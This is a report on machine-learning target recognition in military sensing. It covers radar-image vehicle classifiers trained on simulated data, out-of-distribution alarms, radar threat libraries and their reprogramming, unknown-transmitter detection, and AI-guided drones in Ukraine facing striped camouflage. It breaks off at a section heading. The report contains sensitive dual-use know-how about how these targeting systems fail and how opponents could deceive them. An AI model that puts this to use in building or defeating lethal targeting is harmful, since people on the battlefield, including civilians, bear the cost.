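Most research on the problem uses MSTAR, a set of images that a US programme collected with an airborne radar in 1995. The images show details about 0.3 metres apart, so a seven-metre tank spans about two dozen distinguishable points. The standard test covers ten vehicles: two tanks, four armoured troop carriers and scout cars, a self-propelled howitzer, an anti-aircraft gun, a truck and a bulldozer. Developers train on 3,671 images taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees and test on 3,203 taken at 15 degrees. Both sets show the vehicles from almost every compass direction.

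The test is easier than it appears, because the same individual vehicles, with the same equipment, stand in the same places in both sets, so a classifier can use the background as a clue. Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022), in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, tested the effect of changing the individual vehicle. MSTAR includes three versions of the T-72 tank, with different fittings. A network trained on real images of one version recognised that version 93% of the time and the other two only 72% of the time. For the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, accuracy fell from 80% to 68%. Even a network trained on real images can therefore be much less accurate when an enemy tank has different fittings, such as side skirts.

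SAMPLE, a dataset published in 2019, pairs each of 1,345 real radar images of ten vehicle types with a simulated one. Five of the types also appear in the standard MSTAR test. SAMPLE's makers adjusted the doors and hatches of 3D vehicle models until they matched photographs from the original measurements. According to *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset*, they did this to remove differences between the real and simulated vehicles, so that researchers could study errors in the radar simulation. For instance, the simulated ground is level and has no rocks or plants.

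This design suits research into the causes of the gap, but it makes SAMPLE a poor guide to performance in the field, where nobody will have photographs of every hatch on an enemy vehicle on the day a radar images it. SAMPLE's makers proposed loosening the match between the simulated and real vehicles to find out how much it matters.

### From almost 95% to 66%

A classifier trained only on SAMPLE's simulated images does badly on the real ones unless developers take extra measures. Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) tested several in *Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR*: adding random noise to the training images, switching off random parts of the network during training (dropout), and discouraging the network from complete confidence in any answer (label smoothing). A network trained without these measures got 64% of the real images right. The best combination reached 91%, and averaging the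 answers of several networks reached almost 95%.

Camus and colleagues then made the test slightly less favourable. SAMPLE's makers had shifted each real image so that the vehicle's position exactly matched that in the simulated counterpart, which requires already knowing what the vehicle is. Camus and colleagues restored the original positions and added real images of other versions of the T-72 and BMP-2. But the 3D models still matched the real vehicles for most classes, and the images still covered only 70 degrees of the compass.

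| Training method | Original SAMPLE test | Altered test | Altered test, random shifts in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 63.8% | 33.6% | 38.5% |
| Label smoothing, noise and dropout | 91.1% | 47.9% | 54.8% |
| Adversarial training, noise and dropout | 89.5% | 47.0% | 66.1% |

The 66% in the last column is the best result for any method on the altered test. Comparing it with 95% slightly overstates the loss, because the 95% came from averaged networks. The same method scored 89.5% without averaging, so the like-for-like fall is about 23 percentage points.

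Part of the accuracy loss came from the vehicles' positions in the images and was easy to fix. When the researchers shifted the vehicles by a few random pixels during training, accuracy with the third method rose by 19 points, even though the training images showed the same vehicles as before. The remaining loss is harder to explain because the new test changed both the vehicles and their positions.

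A remedy that raises accuracy on one dataset can lower it on another. Camus and colleagues produced a second set of simulated images from 3D models they found on the internet, and tested on MSTAR vehicles from all directions. On SAMPLE, noise and dropout had raised a plain network's accuracy from 64% to 88%. On the new set, adding noise and dropout to training that already used random shifts lowered accuracy from 43% to 30%. The networks learned the simulated images well every time, so only a test on measured images revealed the failure.

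### How the Salsa study trains a classifier

The same French company, Scalian DS, has since improved these results with a faster simulator called Salsa. In *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) again took one 3D model per vehicle type from the internet. They gave the surfaces standard reflective properties and did not try to match the vehicles in MSTAR. Salsa sends simulated rays at each 3D model, follows them as they bounce, and adds up what returns to the radar. It produced 21,600 images, showing ten vehicles from three downward angles and 720 compass directions, in about seven minutes on one graphics card.

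Each result is an idealised image without noise or blur. The training software turns it into a realistic one, and does so differently every time it goes through the training set. For each image, it draws at random

- the resolution in both directions,
- the brightness and texture of the background,
- the radar's own electronic noise,
- the position of the vehicle in the frame.

The method then applies the blur that a real radar with those properties would produce. In the 2022 version, the average background reflection varied by up to 15 decibels, a factor of about 32 in power. The developers chose a wide range because nobody can know in advance what ground an enemy vehicle will stand on. That version also erased a random half of the brightest points on the vehicle, so the network could not depend on any one of them.

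Next comes adversarial training. The software calculates how the network's error L would change if each pixel of image x became slightly brighter or darker. These rates of change form the gradient g. The software moves the image a short distance in the direction that increases the error fastest:

x′ = x + ε · g / ‖g‖

where ‖g‖ is the length of g and ε sets the size of the change, which was 2 in the 2022 paper. The network then trains on the altered image x′ with the original, correct label. Suppose that a network recognises the howitzer mainly by one faint pixel. The altered image weakens that clue, and the network has to learn others. The calculation adds only one extra pass through the network for each batch of images.

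Adversarial training does not necessarily prepare a classifier for the changes an enemy makes to its vehicles. It trains the classifier on images with small changes to many pixels, whereas a crew that welds plates onto a vehicle or hangs a net over it changes whole groups of radar reflections.

Finally, the researchers average the answers of five networks, each of which classifies 20 slightly shifted copies of the test image.

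In the 2022 paper, a network trained with randomised backgrounds and shifts but no adversarial training reached 50% accuracy, and adversarial training raised this to 67%. A larger network added nearly 7 points, and averaging added about 2. Randomising the background raised accuracy by 7 points compared with using a fixed background close to MSTAR's real one, and by 25 points compared with using a badly chosen one. Randomisation is therefore most useful to a developer who has no measured images and would otherwise have chosen an unsuitable background.

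### The effect of the ground

Salsa was fast enough for Camus and colleagues to repeat the whole process with different kinds of simulated ground and test each version on the real MSTAR images. Networks trained without any coupling between vehicle and ground reached 77.9% accuracy, and those trained with perfectly flat ground reached 79.4%. With nine rough surfaces, accuracy ranged from 82.3% for gently undulating ground to 86.4% for moderately rough bare soil. Compared with the best surface, leaving out roughness lowered accuracy by about 7 points, and choosing the wrong roughness lowered it by up to about 4.

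The 86.4% is somewhat optimistic, because the researchers found the best of the nine surfaces by testing all of them on MSTAR. A developer who had only simulated images could not have done that. Salsa also produced a set of 648,000 images in under four hours, with 30 versions of the ground for each original image. Training drew one version at random each time it used an image. Single networks averaged 86.5%, and five together reached 87%. This was about as good as the best single surface, and more useful because the developer did not need to know which surface that was.

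The researchers could not use MSTAR to test whether these networks also cope better when the ground changes, since all its vehicles apparently stood on the same field. They used new simulated images instead. Networks trained on one surface lost 3.7 points on average when the surface changed, whereas those trained on all the surfaces stayed between 92% and 95%. The researchers distorted the test images to imitate the difference from reality, but the images came from the same simulator and 3D models as the training images. The results are good evidence about the networks' sensitivity to the ground, but weak evidence about their accuracy on real vehicles.

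The choice of simulator matters more than the choice among rough surfaces. In *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, the same team fed identical 3D models to Salsa and to an older simulator. Networks reached 86.4% accuracy when trained on Salsa's images, 80.6% on the older one's and 87.9% on both. The two programs simplify radar physics in different ways, so their errors partly compensate for each other.

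Many of the remaining errors were mild. A fifth of the T-72 images were classified as the T-62, an older tank of similar shape and size. Counting both as "main battle tank" raises accuracy to 92%. Whether the confusion matters depends on the commander's intent. It may be harmless if the order is to find tanks, but not if only one side has T-62s. Even a correct label of "T-72" does not identify whose tank it is, because several armies use it.

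### Fifty networks and a great deal of noise

A commander using a classifier in the field doesn't know which of its labels are wrong. If an out-of-distribution detector raised more alarms whenever accuracy fell, the commander could use the alarms to estimate the error rate. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, tested this idea at US Navy and Air Force laboratories.

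Researchers trained 50 networks of the same design, with different random starting weights, on 806 simulated images from the SAMPLE dataset. Without further measures, the networks correctly classified between 11% and 26% of 539 real images. Guessing among the ten classes would give about 10%.

The researchers then added fresh random noise to every pixel during training:

x_noisy = min(1, max(−1, x + n)), with n drawn from N(0, σ)

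Pixel values run from −1 to 1, and the minimum and maximum keep the result within that range. The best noise level was σ = 1.2, more than half the full range, and it left the vehicles barely recognisable. Accuracy on the same real images rose to between 73% and 92%. Rainey and colleagues presume that heavy noise trained the networks to rely less on the background and on individual pixels.

The researchers still needed real images to choose the value 1.2, which they found by trying various levels and checking the results on those images. This check is impossible for an enemy vehicle that nobody has measured. Guessing the value would be risky, because noise and dropout reduced accuracy in the French experiments.

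### The nearest-neighbour outlier test

To detect unfamiliar images, Rainey and colleagues used a method from Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*. A neural network turns an image x into a list of numbers φ(x), its features, just before it chooses a label. In these networks the list has 256 numbers. The test scales it to length 1:

z = φ(x) / ‖φ(x)‖

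It does the same for a reference set of images like those in training, and measures the distance from z to the k-th closest reference image z₍ₖ₎:

dₖ(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

The image is flagged if dₖ(x) > T. Rainey and colleagues set the threshold T so that 1% of the reference images would be flagged. The figures below use k = 1, the distance to the nearest neighbour, but k = 10 and k = 100 gave similar results.

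The method needs no examples of unfamiliar objects, which is useful when the object is a secret weapon. Sun and colleagues developed it to detect objects from classes absent from training, and it worked less well when those objects resembled known ones. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar photographs, their better version also accepted 11% of unfamiliar images on average across five collections, but 39% from a collection of small photographs similar in style to the training set.

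### Flags and errors

Rainey and colleagues closely examined four of the 50 networks, chosen to span the range from least to most accurate on real images. The table gives the lowest and highest figures among the four.

| Test images | Flagged as outliers | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise as in training | 1–2% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real, at similar downward angles | 16–32% | 69–87% |
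| Real, at about 30 degrees, two vehicle types | 82–96% | 26–81% |
| Photographs of small objects | 100% | No correct class |
| Random noise | 100% | No correct class |

The detector flagged every photograph and every patch of noise. Among the vehicle images, however, all four networks flagged the clean simulated ones more often than the real ones, even though they classified the clean ones more accurately. A likely reason is that the networks had trained only on noisy images, so the clean ones lay far from the reference set although their vehicles were easier to recognise. An officer who judged reliability by the alarm rate would have trusted the classifier more on the real images, where it was less accurate.

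The results at 30 degrees support the same conclusion. The network that flagged the most images, 96%, was also the most accurate, with 81% right. Two others had been almost equally good on the earlier set of real images, at 81% and 82%, but scored 68% and 45% at 30 degrees. These figures are rough because there were only 114 images, but such a wide gap suggests that accuracy at one angle may be a poor guide to accuracy at another.

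Among the 1,345 real images at familiar angles, the errors divide as follows. The counts follow from the percentages that Rainey and colleagues report.

| Network | Flagged, right | Flagged, wrong | Not flagged, right | Not flagged, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 212 | 194 | 716 | 223 |
| B | 280 | 128 | 794 | 143 |
| C | 154 | 59 | 937 | 195 |
| D | 336 | 96 | 837 | 76 |

About two thirds of the flagged images had the correct label. More than half of all errors were on unflagged images, as were over three quarters of network C's errors.

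Rainey and colleagues conclude that the test is not a good proxy for whether a network can do its task. That seems right, but the flags on real images were somewhat informative. The four networks together mislabelled 33% of the flagged images and 16% of the others. Across all 50 networks, those with fewer flags on the real images tended to be more accurate (correlation of 0.36, p = 0.01). For the other three sets of vehicle images, the researchers found no statistically significant relation between flags and accuracy.

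If a unit sent every flagged image to an analyst who never made a mistake and accepted the classifier's answer for the rest, accuracy would rise from 87% to 94% with network D and from 69% to 83% with network A. The flags help, since having the analyst check the same number of images at random would raise network D's accuracy to only about 91%. With network A, 223 wrong labels would still go unchecked. Real analysts would do worse, because SAR images are hard for people to interpret too.

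The experiment did not test the most important case for semantic shift, which is an eleventh type of vehicle, such as a new missile launcher on a familiar truck chassis. Its only unknown classes were photographs and random noise, neither of which resembles a military vehicle. The 39% missed in Sun and colleagues' harder test suggests that the detector would miss some new vehicles too.

### Ten vehicles and no opponent

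In all these accuracy tests, every image contains one of ten known vehicle types, already cut out of the surrounding scene. A system in use must first find the vehicles in an image covering many square kilometres, mostly of fields, buildings and trees. The percentages above do not include errors made at that stage.

The real images are also three decades old. Zhou and colleagues write that results on MSTAR are getting close to the maximum under standard conditions, so the dataset no longer distinguishes good methods from better ones. They list a newer Chinese collection, ATRNet-STAR, with 40 vehicle types and 194,324 images. More vehicle types and scenes would give a better estimate of how well a classifier handles ordinary variation.

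The fittings and ground in MSTAR varied with how the vehicles happened to be equipped and parked. No crew was trying to defeat the classifier, and the researchers added no decoys or improvised armour. The figures of 86% and 87% therefore measure how well training in a simulator transfers to real vehicles when no one is trying to deceive the classifier.

Real radar images remain the best protection against a misleading simulator. The French team reports similar results from a second trial with different vehicles and a different radar, but gives no figures. The developers never saw the test images in that trial. The team concludes that real images seem more useful for adjusting the simulator and checking the finished classifier than for training. A force may have only a few real images of enemy equipment, probably from peacetime flights, when the vehicles may carry different fittings than in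 wartime.

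## Radars that are not in the threat library

Unlike the vehicles in the radar images, an air defence radar has to transmit pulses to find aircraft. The echo must travel back to the radar and arrives much weaker than the pulse that reached the aircraft, so an aircraft can often detect a radar before the radar can detect the aircraft. A radar warning receiver uses this head start to identify the type of radar, because the crew can ignore a weather radar but may have to react immediately to one that guides missiles.

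### How a warning receiver identifies a radar

The receiver measures several features of the incoming pulses:

- the carrier frequency, which is the radio frequency of the transmission,
- the pulse width, or how long each pulse lasts,
- the pulse repetition interval, or the time from one pulse to the next,
- the modulation, which is any pattern of frequency or phase changes within the pulse.

A common modulation is the chirp, in which the frequency sweeps up or down during the pulse. *BladeSEI* (White, Jones and colleagues, 2026) adds received power to the usual features.

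Several radars usually transmit at once, so the receiver first has to sort the pulses by source, a step called de-interleaving. Suppose two radars each send a pulse every 1,000 microseconds, the second 300 microseconds after the first. Pulses arrive at 0, 300, 1,000, 1,300, 2,000 and 2,300 microseconds. The gaps alternate between 300 and 700 microseconds, although neither radar uses those intervals. If the radars transmit on different frequencies, the receiver can sort the pulses by frequency and find the true interval of 1,000 microseconds in each group.

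It then compares each group with the threat library, the stored descriptions of known radars. In a simplified version, the entry for radar j matches if

| mᵢ − lᵢⱼ | ≤ tᵢ for every feature i

where mᵢ is the measured value, lᵢⱼ is the value in the library and tᵢ is the tolerance. Wide tolerances allow for measurement errors and for small differences between radars of the same type, but they also let an unknown radar match an entry that happens to be close. Narrow tolerances leave more signals without a name, including some from known radars.

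Matching a radar signal against a threat library does not require machine learning, since people write the library and the receiver only compares numbers. But like a trained classifier, the receiver can identify only the kinds of signal that somebody has already recorded or predicted.

### Changing waveforms and wartime reserve modes

A software-defined radar generates its waveform with a program, so it can change its frequency, pulse width and modulation from one pulse to the next. White and colleagues write that such changes make the usual sorting methods fail. If the first radar in the example chose a new frequency for every pulse, each frequency group would contain a single pulse, and the receiver would have no interval to measure. One radar might then appear as several. A software-defined system could also imitate several different radars at once.

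The library could list the full range of values that such a radar uses instead of a single value. But as the ranges widen, they begin to overlap with those of other radars, and a measurement in the overlap is no longer enough to identify the radar.

Even a radar with a steady, easily measured signal can have wartime reserve modes, which are settings that a military avoids using in peacetime so that nobody can record them. JED's *Why EW Training Must Shift from Fixed Threats to Dynamic Adaptability* (2025) reports the view of David Coyle, a former US Air Force officer, that modern threat systems have hundreds or thousands of modes, some of which the United States may never have seen. Coyle runs a company that sells programmable emitters for training against such threats, so he has an interest in emphasising the problem. But the exact number matters little, because a library that covers 990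 of a radar's 1,000 modes is useless against it when the operators switch to one of the other ten.

A known radar in a reserve mode is a case of covariate shift, and a new type of radar is one of semantic shift. Either way, the receiver may report the signal as unknown, which at least warns the crew to be careful. Or it may match the signal to the wrong library entry, and the crew might then ignore a missile radar or treat a neutral ship's radar as hostile.

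### Reprogramming mission data

The conventional remedy is to record the new signal and rewrite the library. On US aircraft, the library is part of a mission data file, which the Air Force's 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing produces. DVIDS's *ACC command team gets inside look at Air Force’s EMSO wing* (2026) describes these files as digital libraries that let aircraft identify and counter threats.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35* describes the process for the F-35, whose sensors record signals during a flight. After the aircraft lands, the data goes to reprogramming centres in the United States, where engineers look for changes and decide whether any justify an update. If so, they rewrite the file and send it back to the units. Colonel Larry Fenner, who took command of the Spectrum Warfare Wing in July 2024, said that this historically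 happened once or twice a year.

During the Cold War, a fix could take weeks or months to reach the field, according to DefenseScoop's *‘We can go faster’ on EW reprogramming* (2024). Earlier commanders of the wing set a target of three hours for priority threats and called it a "moonshot". By June 2024 Colonel Josh Koslov, then the commander, considered it within reach (Losey, 2024, *US Air Force says it’s on verge of rapid electronic warfare updates*). Fenner refused to set his own target because people might relax once they had met it.

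It is hard to tell how close the wing has come to three hours. It tested how fast it could work in a crisis in an exercise called Rapid Raven, but Fenner told DefenseScoop only that the answer was "pretty fast". According to an October 2024 US Navy press release, which Air & Space Forces Magazine cites, the squadron that handles F-35 mission data had cut days from the timeline for the Marine Corps and halved the production time. If halving it saved days, about as many days remained, so routine production still took far longer than three hours.

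Breaking Defense's *As EW proliferates, Air Force Spectrum Warfare Wing speeds organic waveform development* (2025) reports that the wing has halved the time it takes to reprogram waveforms in some cases. These appear to be the signals that US systems transmit against an enemy, so the figure does not show how quickly the wing can add an unknown radar to the threat library.

A simple model, with invented numbers, shows how much speed can achieve. Suppose that an opponent replaces one radar mode with another every T days, and that an update reaches all aircraft τ days after the first recording. If τ is smaller than T, the library is up to date for a fraction

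1 − τ / T

of the time. If the mode changes every 30 days, a 15-day update keeps the library current half the time, a three-day update 90% of the time, and a three-hour update more than 99% of the time. If the mode changes every day, the three-day update is always too late, while the three-hour one still works 87.5% of the time.

Even the fastest update cannot help the first crew to meet a reserve mode, because work on the update starts only after somebody has recorded that mode. Updates also cannot keep up with a radar that changes its waveform with each pulse. At 1,000 pulses a second, that radar sends 10.8 million pulses in three hours. Engineers would have to find something that stays the same across the pulses and put that in the library.

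War supplies recordings that peacetime collection cannot. DefenseScoop's *Air Force unit works to reprogram electronic warfare system on F-16s* (2024) describes how one of the wing's squadrons helped reprogram the electronic warfare systems of F-16s for Ukraine. This work now gives the squadron combat data.

### The risks of a faster update

Shorter timelines leave less time to check a file before crews rely on it. Aronson's *Breathing AIR into MDF reprogramming* describes a risk matrix that the wing uses to balance speed against technical review. Squadrons use the matrix to tell commanders how risky a file is, so that the commanders can decide whether to accept that risk. An error may be worth accepting if it only adds a few false warnings, but not if it labels a friendly radar as hostile.

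An updated threat library will not be enough if the aircraft needs new software before it can measure the feature that distinguishes a new radar. The aircraft's own software is separate from its mission data and changes much more slowly, and new versions can break functions that used to work. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, the Pentagon operational test office's report for the year to September 2025, states that testers filed 17 deficiency reports on one version of the software, many of them about functions that had worked in earlier versions. That version had still not reached the field more than 45 months after its first test flight.

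The centralised process is also an attractive target for attackers, because a corrupted file could mislead every aircraft that loads it. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* says that in 2024 testers began to examine the cyber defences of the US Reprogramming Laboratory, which supplies the F-35's mission data.

### Cognitive electronic warfare

The alternative is to analyse the unknown signal during the mission. DARPA's Adaptive Radar Countermeasures programme, which began in 2012, aimed to let aircraft counter new or changing radars without waiting for an entry in the library. Engineers often call this approach cognitive electronic warfare. The system has to characterise the signal, choose a response and infer whether it worked.

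To characterise a signal, the system does not necessarily need to name the radar. Physics limits which waveforms suit which purpose. For example, a radar with a constant pulse repetition interval T can measure distance without ambiguity only up to

R = cT / 2

where c is the speed of light. An interval of 1,000 microseconds gives 150 kilometres. A much shorter interval suggests that the radar is concerned with closer aircraft or is measuring their speed. The evidence is not conclusive, because a radar can vary its intervals to resolve the ambiguity, but it applies to radars that no one has recorded before.

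The AI might respond to an unknown radar by warning the pilot, changing the route or jamming the radar. The most technically effective response may fall outside the commander's intent. For example, jamming can reveal an aircraft that was supposed to stay hidden, or disrupt a friendly or civilian radar. A run-time monitor could block transmissions on forbidden frequencies or during phases of the mission that require radio silence.

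Inferring the effect is probably the hardest part, since the aircraft cannot see the enemy operator's screen. It can observe only what the radar transmits next. In an invented example, the system initially gives its response a 50% chance of having worked. A radar that has lost its target changes mode within a few seconds 60% of the time, while an undisturbed one does so 30% of the time. If the mode changes, the probability that the response worked rises to

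0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 67%

If the radar changes its waveform with each pulse anyway, the change is equally likely in both cases and the probability stays at 50%. The radars against which a cognitive system is most needed therefore give it the least feedback. An opponent who knows how the system learns could also deliberately react to responses that do not work, teaching it to prefer them.

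Developers would probably have to do much of the training on simulated radars, which raises the problem of delay again. Grimes, Green and colleagues (2025) write in *Simulating the Skies* that accrediting a simulated threat model for official use can take months, while an opponent can modify a drone in weeks.

In December 2024 the wing had no cognitive system of this kind, and Fenner was still looking for software to pick out unfamiliar signals in recordings at the reprogramming centres. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a tool that flagged unfamiliar signals in flight and sent them back before landing would be "game-changing", but that he had not seen one. A year later, Coyle said that other companies were still developing receivers that classify new signals in real time. The F-35 is due to receive new electronic warfare functions with upgraded hardware, but DOT&E reports that the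 programme fielded no new combat capability in the 2025 fiscal year.

### Detecting a transmitter that was absent from training

A cognitive system must first notice that a signal is unknown. Open-set recognition is meant to do this by allowing the answer "none of the known transmitters". Much of the published work uses communications equipment, for which public recordings are easier to get. It also tends to identify individual transmitters rather than types of radar. This is called radio-frequency fingerprinting, and it relies on small imperfections in each transmitter's hardware that slightly alter its signal.

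Mondal and Sundaramoorthi (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors for Open-Set RF Fingerprinting*, tested this on recordings of four 4G base stations in Salt Lake City, made on two days. They trained a network on three of the stations and withheld the fourth. For each signal x, the network produces a score v_c for every known class c. The detector combines these scores into an energy:

E(x) = − log Σ_c exp(v_c)

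Suppose there are three known classes. A signal with scores of 8, 1 and 0 has an energy of about −8.0, while a signal with scores of 2, 1 and 1 has an energy of about −2.6. The second signal doesn't strongly resemble any of the classes, and its higher energy makes the detector more likely to flag it as unknown.

Before calculating the energy, the detector adjusts the network's internal features, for example by cutting off unusually large values. The researchers compared three kinds of adjustment, which had one, three and seven settings respectively. To choose the settings without examples of unknown transmitters, they treated some of the known ones as unknown. Each station on each day counted as a separate class, which gave six classes. The researchers trained six more networks, each on data that left out two of the classes, and chose the settings that best separated the omitted classes from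 the rest.

The measure of success was the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unknown signal gets a higher score than a randomly chosen known one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Withheld station, day 1 | Withheld station, day 2 | Both days together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One setting | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Three settings | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
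| Seven settings | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.90 |

In each row, the network, settings and withheld station are the same for both days. But the simplest detector went from very good on the first day to no better than guessing on the second. Mondal and Sundaramoorthi suggest that the withheld station's signals looked more like those of the known stations to the network on the second day.

The last column looks favourable because five sixths of the withheld station's recordings came from the easier day. If each day had equal weight, the results would be 0.71, 0.82 and 0.85. A force that tested the detectors only on the first day would have had no warning of the drop.

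Tuning on real examples of the unknown transmitter did not always help either. When the researchers tuned the seven-setting detector on the withheld station's signals from day 2, it scored 0.45 on that station's signals from day 1, which is worse than guessing. They attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the settings fitted peculiarities of the day 2 recordings. The same could happen to a detector tuned on a few intercepts of one new radar.

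The choice of which transmitter to withhold also matters. Mondal and Sundaramoorthi withheld only one station, but they cite earlier work by Hanna and colleagues in which performance depended strongly on which transmitters were known and which unknown. A single AUROC is therefore a poor guide to performance on the next unknown transmitter unless the researchers have repeated the test with many different ones withheld.

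The results also depend on what the transmitters send. In *Design Principles of Zero-Shot Self-Supervised Unknown Emitter Detectors*, Krasnov, Milosheski and colleagues (2025) compared transmitters that all send the same message with transmitters that send different ones. Identical messages make the task artificially easy, because most of the remaining differences come from the hardware. With different messages, plotting the signal's measured values as points on a plane, without their order in time, gave an AUROC up to 20 percentage points higher than using the raw sequence. A radar that changes its waveform with every pulse resembles a transmitter that sends different messages, so results from identical messages are probably too optimistic for it.

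### RadarML and BladeSEI

Researchers have had few public recordings of radar pulses to work with. *RadarML* (White, Hosford and Ritchie, 2026) reports that very few papers on recognising radar signals use measured data, and that many define the types of modulation differently, which makes their results hard to compare. The RadarML dataset is public and contains about two million recorded pulses with 12 types of modulation. Three receiver channels recorded each transmission, so the number of separate pulses sent is about a third of that. The dataset is useful for comparing ways to recognise modulation, but not for telling transmitters apart, because a single device generated every pulse.

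BladeSEI fills the second gap with pulses from 12 software-defined radios. The researchers bought the radios in one batch to keep the differences between them small. They recorded them on two consecutive days and again after heating them on a plate at 70 °C. Four receiver channels used different combinations of antenna and amplifier. This design addresses the risk that a classifier appears to recognise a transmitter but has learned the quirks of the receiver or the recording session, and would therefore fail on another aircraft or another day.

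White and colleagues published first results for one channel and one session. When the signal was about 300 times as powerful as the noise, their best network identified the radios almost perfectly, with an F1 score, which combines missed and false identifications, above 0.98 out of 1. When the signal was only 10 times as powerful, the score was 0.71 for simple pulses and 0.57 for chirps, and when signal and noise were equally strong, the network was close to guessing. Because the training and test pulses came from the same session, the results do not yet show whether the networks learned to recognise only the radios or partly the session. White and colleagues left the comparison across days, receivers and temperatures to future work. The test also included no unknown transmitters.

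The researchers recorded both datasets in an anechoic chamber, a room whose walls absorb radio waves. This is a sensible start because it rules out weather and echoes from passing traffic as causes if accuracy falls between the first and second day. But the recordings also lack the echoes from hills and buildings that distort a pulse on its way to a real aircraft, and the hundreds of other signals that may overlap with it. Nor do they include an opponent choosing waveforms to confuse the receiver.

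### An invented example: nine real alarms in 58

Known signals are also likely to far outnumber unknown ones on a battlefield, which affects how far a crew can trust an alarm. Suppose a receiver picks up 1,000 signals, of which 10 come from unknown radars. A detector flags 90% of the unknown signals and wrongly flags 5% of the known ones. It catches 9 of the 10 unknown radars but also raises about 49 false alarms among the 990 known signals. Only about 9 of 58 alarms, or 15%, are real.

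In general, if a share p of the signals is unknown, and the detector flags a share h of the unknown signals and a share f of the known ones, the share of alarms that are real is

ph / (ph + (1 − p)f)

The detector in the example is better than any in the base station experiment. If the scores of known and unknown signals follow bell curves of equal width, catching 90% of unknown signals with a 5% false alarm rate corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.98, compared with 0.95 for the best result in the table above. To make half the alarms real, the developers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.9% without missing any more unknown radars.

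An alarm from the same detector is more likely to be real when unknown signals are common. If an opponent switches to reserve modes and 100 of the 1,000 signals are unknown, the detector raises 90 real alarms and 45 false ones, so two thirds are real. A crew that had learned to ignore the alarm in peacetime would then be ignoring mostly real alarms.

An alarm that is usually false can still help a reprogramming centre, because analysts need to examine 58 signals instead of 1,000. But if each takes ten minutes, one analyst needs almost ten hours. The centre would need at least four analysts to finish within the three-hour target, with little time left to write and check the new file. A pilot has only seconds and cannot examine 58 alarms. The receiver could require two alarms in a row before it warns the pilot. If the errors were independent, this would reduce the false alarms from about 49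 to two or three, and the detector would still catch about eight of the ten unknown radars. But errors are often not independent, because a known radar whose signal reflects off a hillside may look unfamiliar in both measurements.

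## Decoys and painted vehicles in Ukraine

A crew can disguise a radar by changing its signal, or a truck by repainting it. In late May 2026, photographs began to circulate of Russian army trucks in Ukraine covered in black and white stripes, apparently to stop the software on Ukrainian attack drones from recognising them. The stripes are a deliberate covariate shift, because they change how the truck looks but not its correct label.

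By then, Ukraine had begun a campaign of "middle strikes" against Russian supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front, according to RFE/RL. The Lithuanian news site Lrytas, citing The Telegraph, reports that such attacks quadrupled between February and May, and that the open-source group Tochnyi located 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May.

### What the operator selects and what the software tracks

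The drone most closely associated with the stripes is the Hornet, a US-made foam aircraft with a wingspan of 2.2 metres and a reported price of about $6,000. Ukraine has used it since the spring of 2025. Its manufacturer publishes no specifications, so much of what is known about its cameras comes from Russian examinations of wreckage, which *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) summarises.

Crews launch the Hornet from a catapult, and it usually flies along a supply road at up to 200 metres. Intelligence officers tell the crew beforehand which types of vehicle and cargo matter most, an officer of Ukraine's Azov corps explained in TWZ's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*. The software searches the drone's video for objects that look like targets and shows them to the operator. In a video described in France 24's *How a kamikaze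 drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026), a red square marks the potential target.

The operator then decides what to attack. *How U.S.-made AI Hornet drones paralyze Russian logistics on Pokrovsk front* (Okunev, 2026) describes the procedure, based on several days spent with a Hornet crew. The operator gives a "confirm" command and places a cursor over the vehicle. The software locks on and steers the drone to impact, even if the driver speeds up or swerves.

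The drone typically locks on 300 to 500 metres from the target. It cruises at 100 to 120 kilometres per hour and can reach 200 in a dive, so the final run lasts about 5 to 18 seconds.

New paint on a truck can defeat the software that detects it without affecting the software that tracks it. A detector has to recognize trucks by their appearance, but a tracker starts after the operator has pointed at the truck and only has to find the same patch of the picture in each new frame.

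A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian government initiative for military technology, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises drone strikes. The Azov officer told TWZ that the software can recognise a target and attack it without an operator, but that the unit's policy leaves the decision to a person. Commanders could therefore change this policy without waiting for new technology.

### When the link is lost

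Trench Art, a military news site, reports that once the operator has confirmed a target, the software can steer the Hornet to a precise hit even if the operator loses contact. This makes most truck-mounted jammers ineffective. Without contact, however, the operator can't call off the attack if a civilian bus pulls alongside the target in the last few seconds.

Shumlianskyi cites reports of Hornets that missed during the automatic dive because the software failed to account for small obstacles, and of others that switched targets and attacked infantry. He takes the change of target as a sign that soldiers may be on the list of priority targets. An operator could also have changed the target, or the tracker could have lost the vehicle and started following the men beside it. Only the tracking error would be a malfunction, and people on the ground could not tell which of the three had happened.

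The earlier a drone loses its link to the operator, the more it depends on its software. Experts interviewed by UNN, a Ukrainian news agency, describe drones that an operator guides to the target area and that can then search for targets on their own. Such a drone carries stored images of tanks, armoured vehicles and other equipment, and heads for the object that best matches them. One of the experts warned that an error during an autonomous flight of 200 kilometres could make the drone a threat to friendly forces or civilians. Irina Terekh, who heads the Ukrainian weapons maker Fire Point, told UNN that a human still has to be involved at this stage.

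Paint could matter most in this mode, because nobody is watching the video to correct the software.

### The striped trucks

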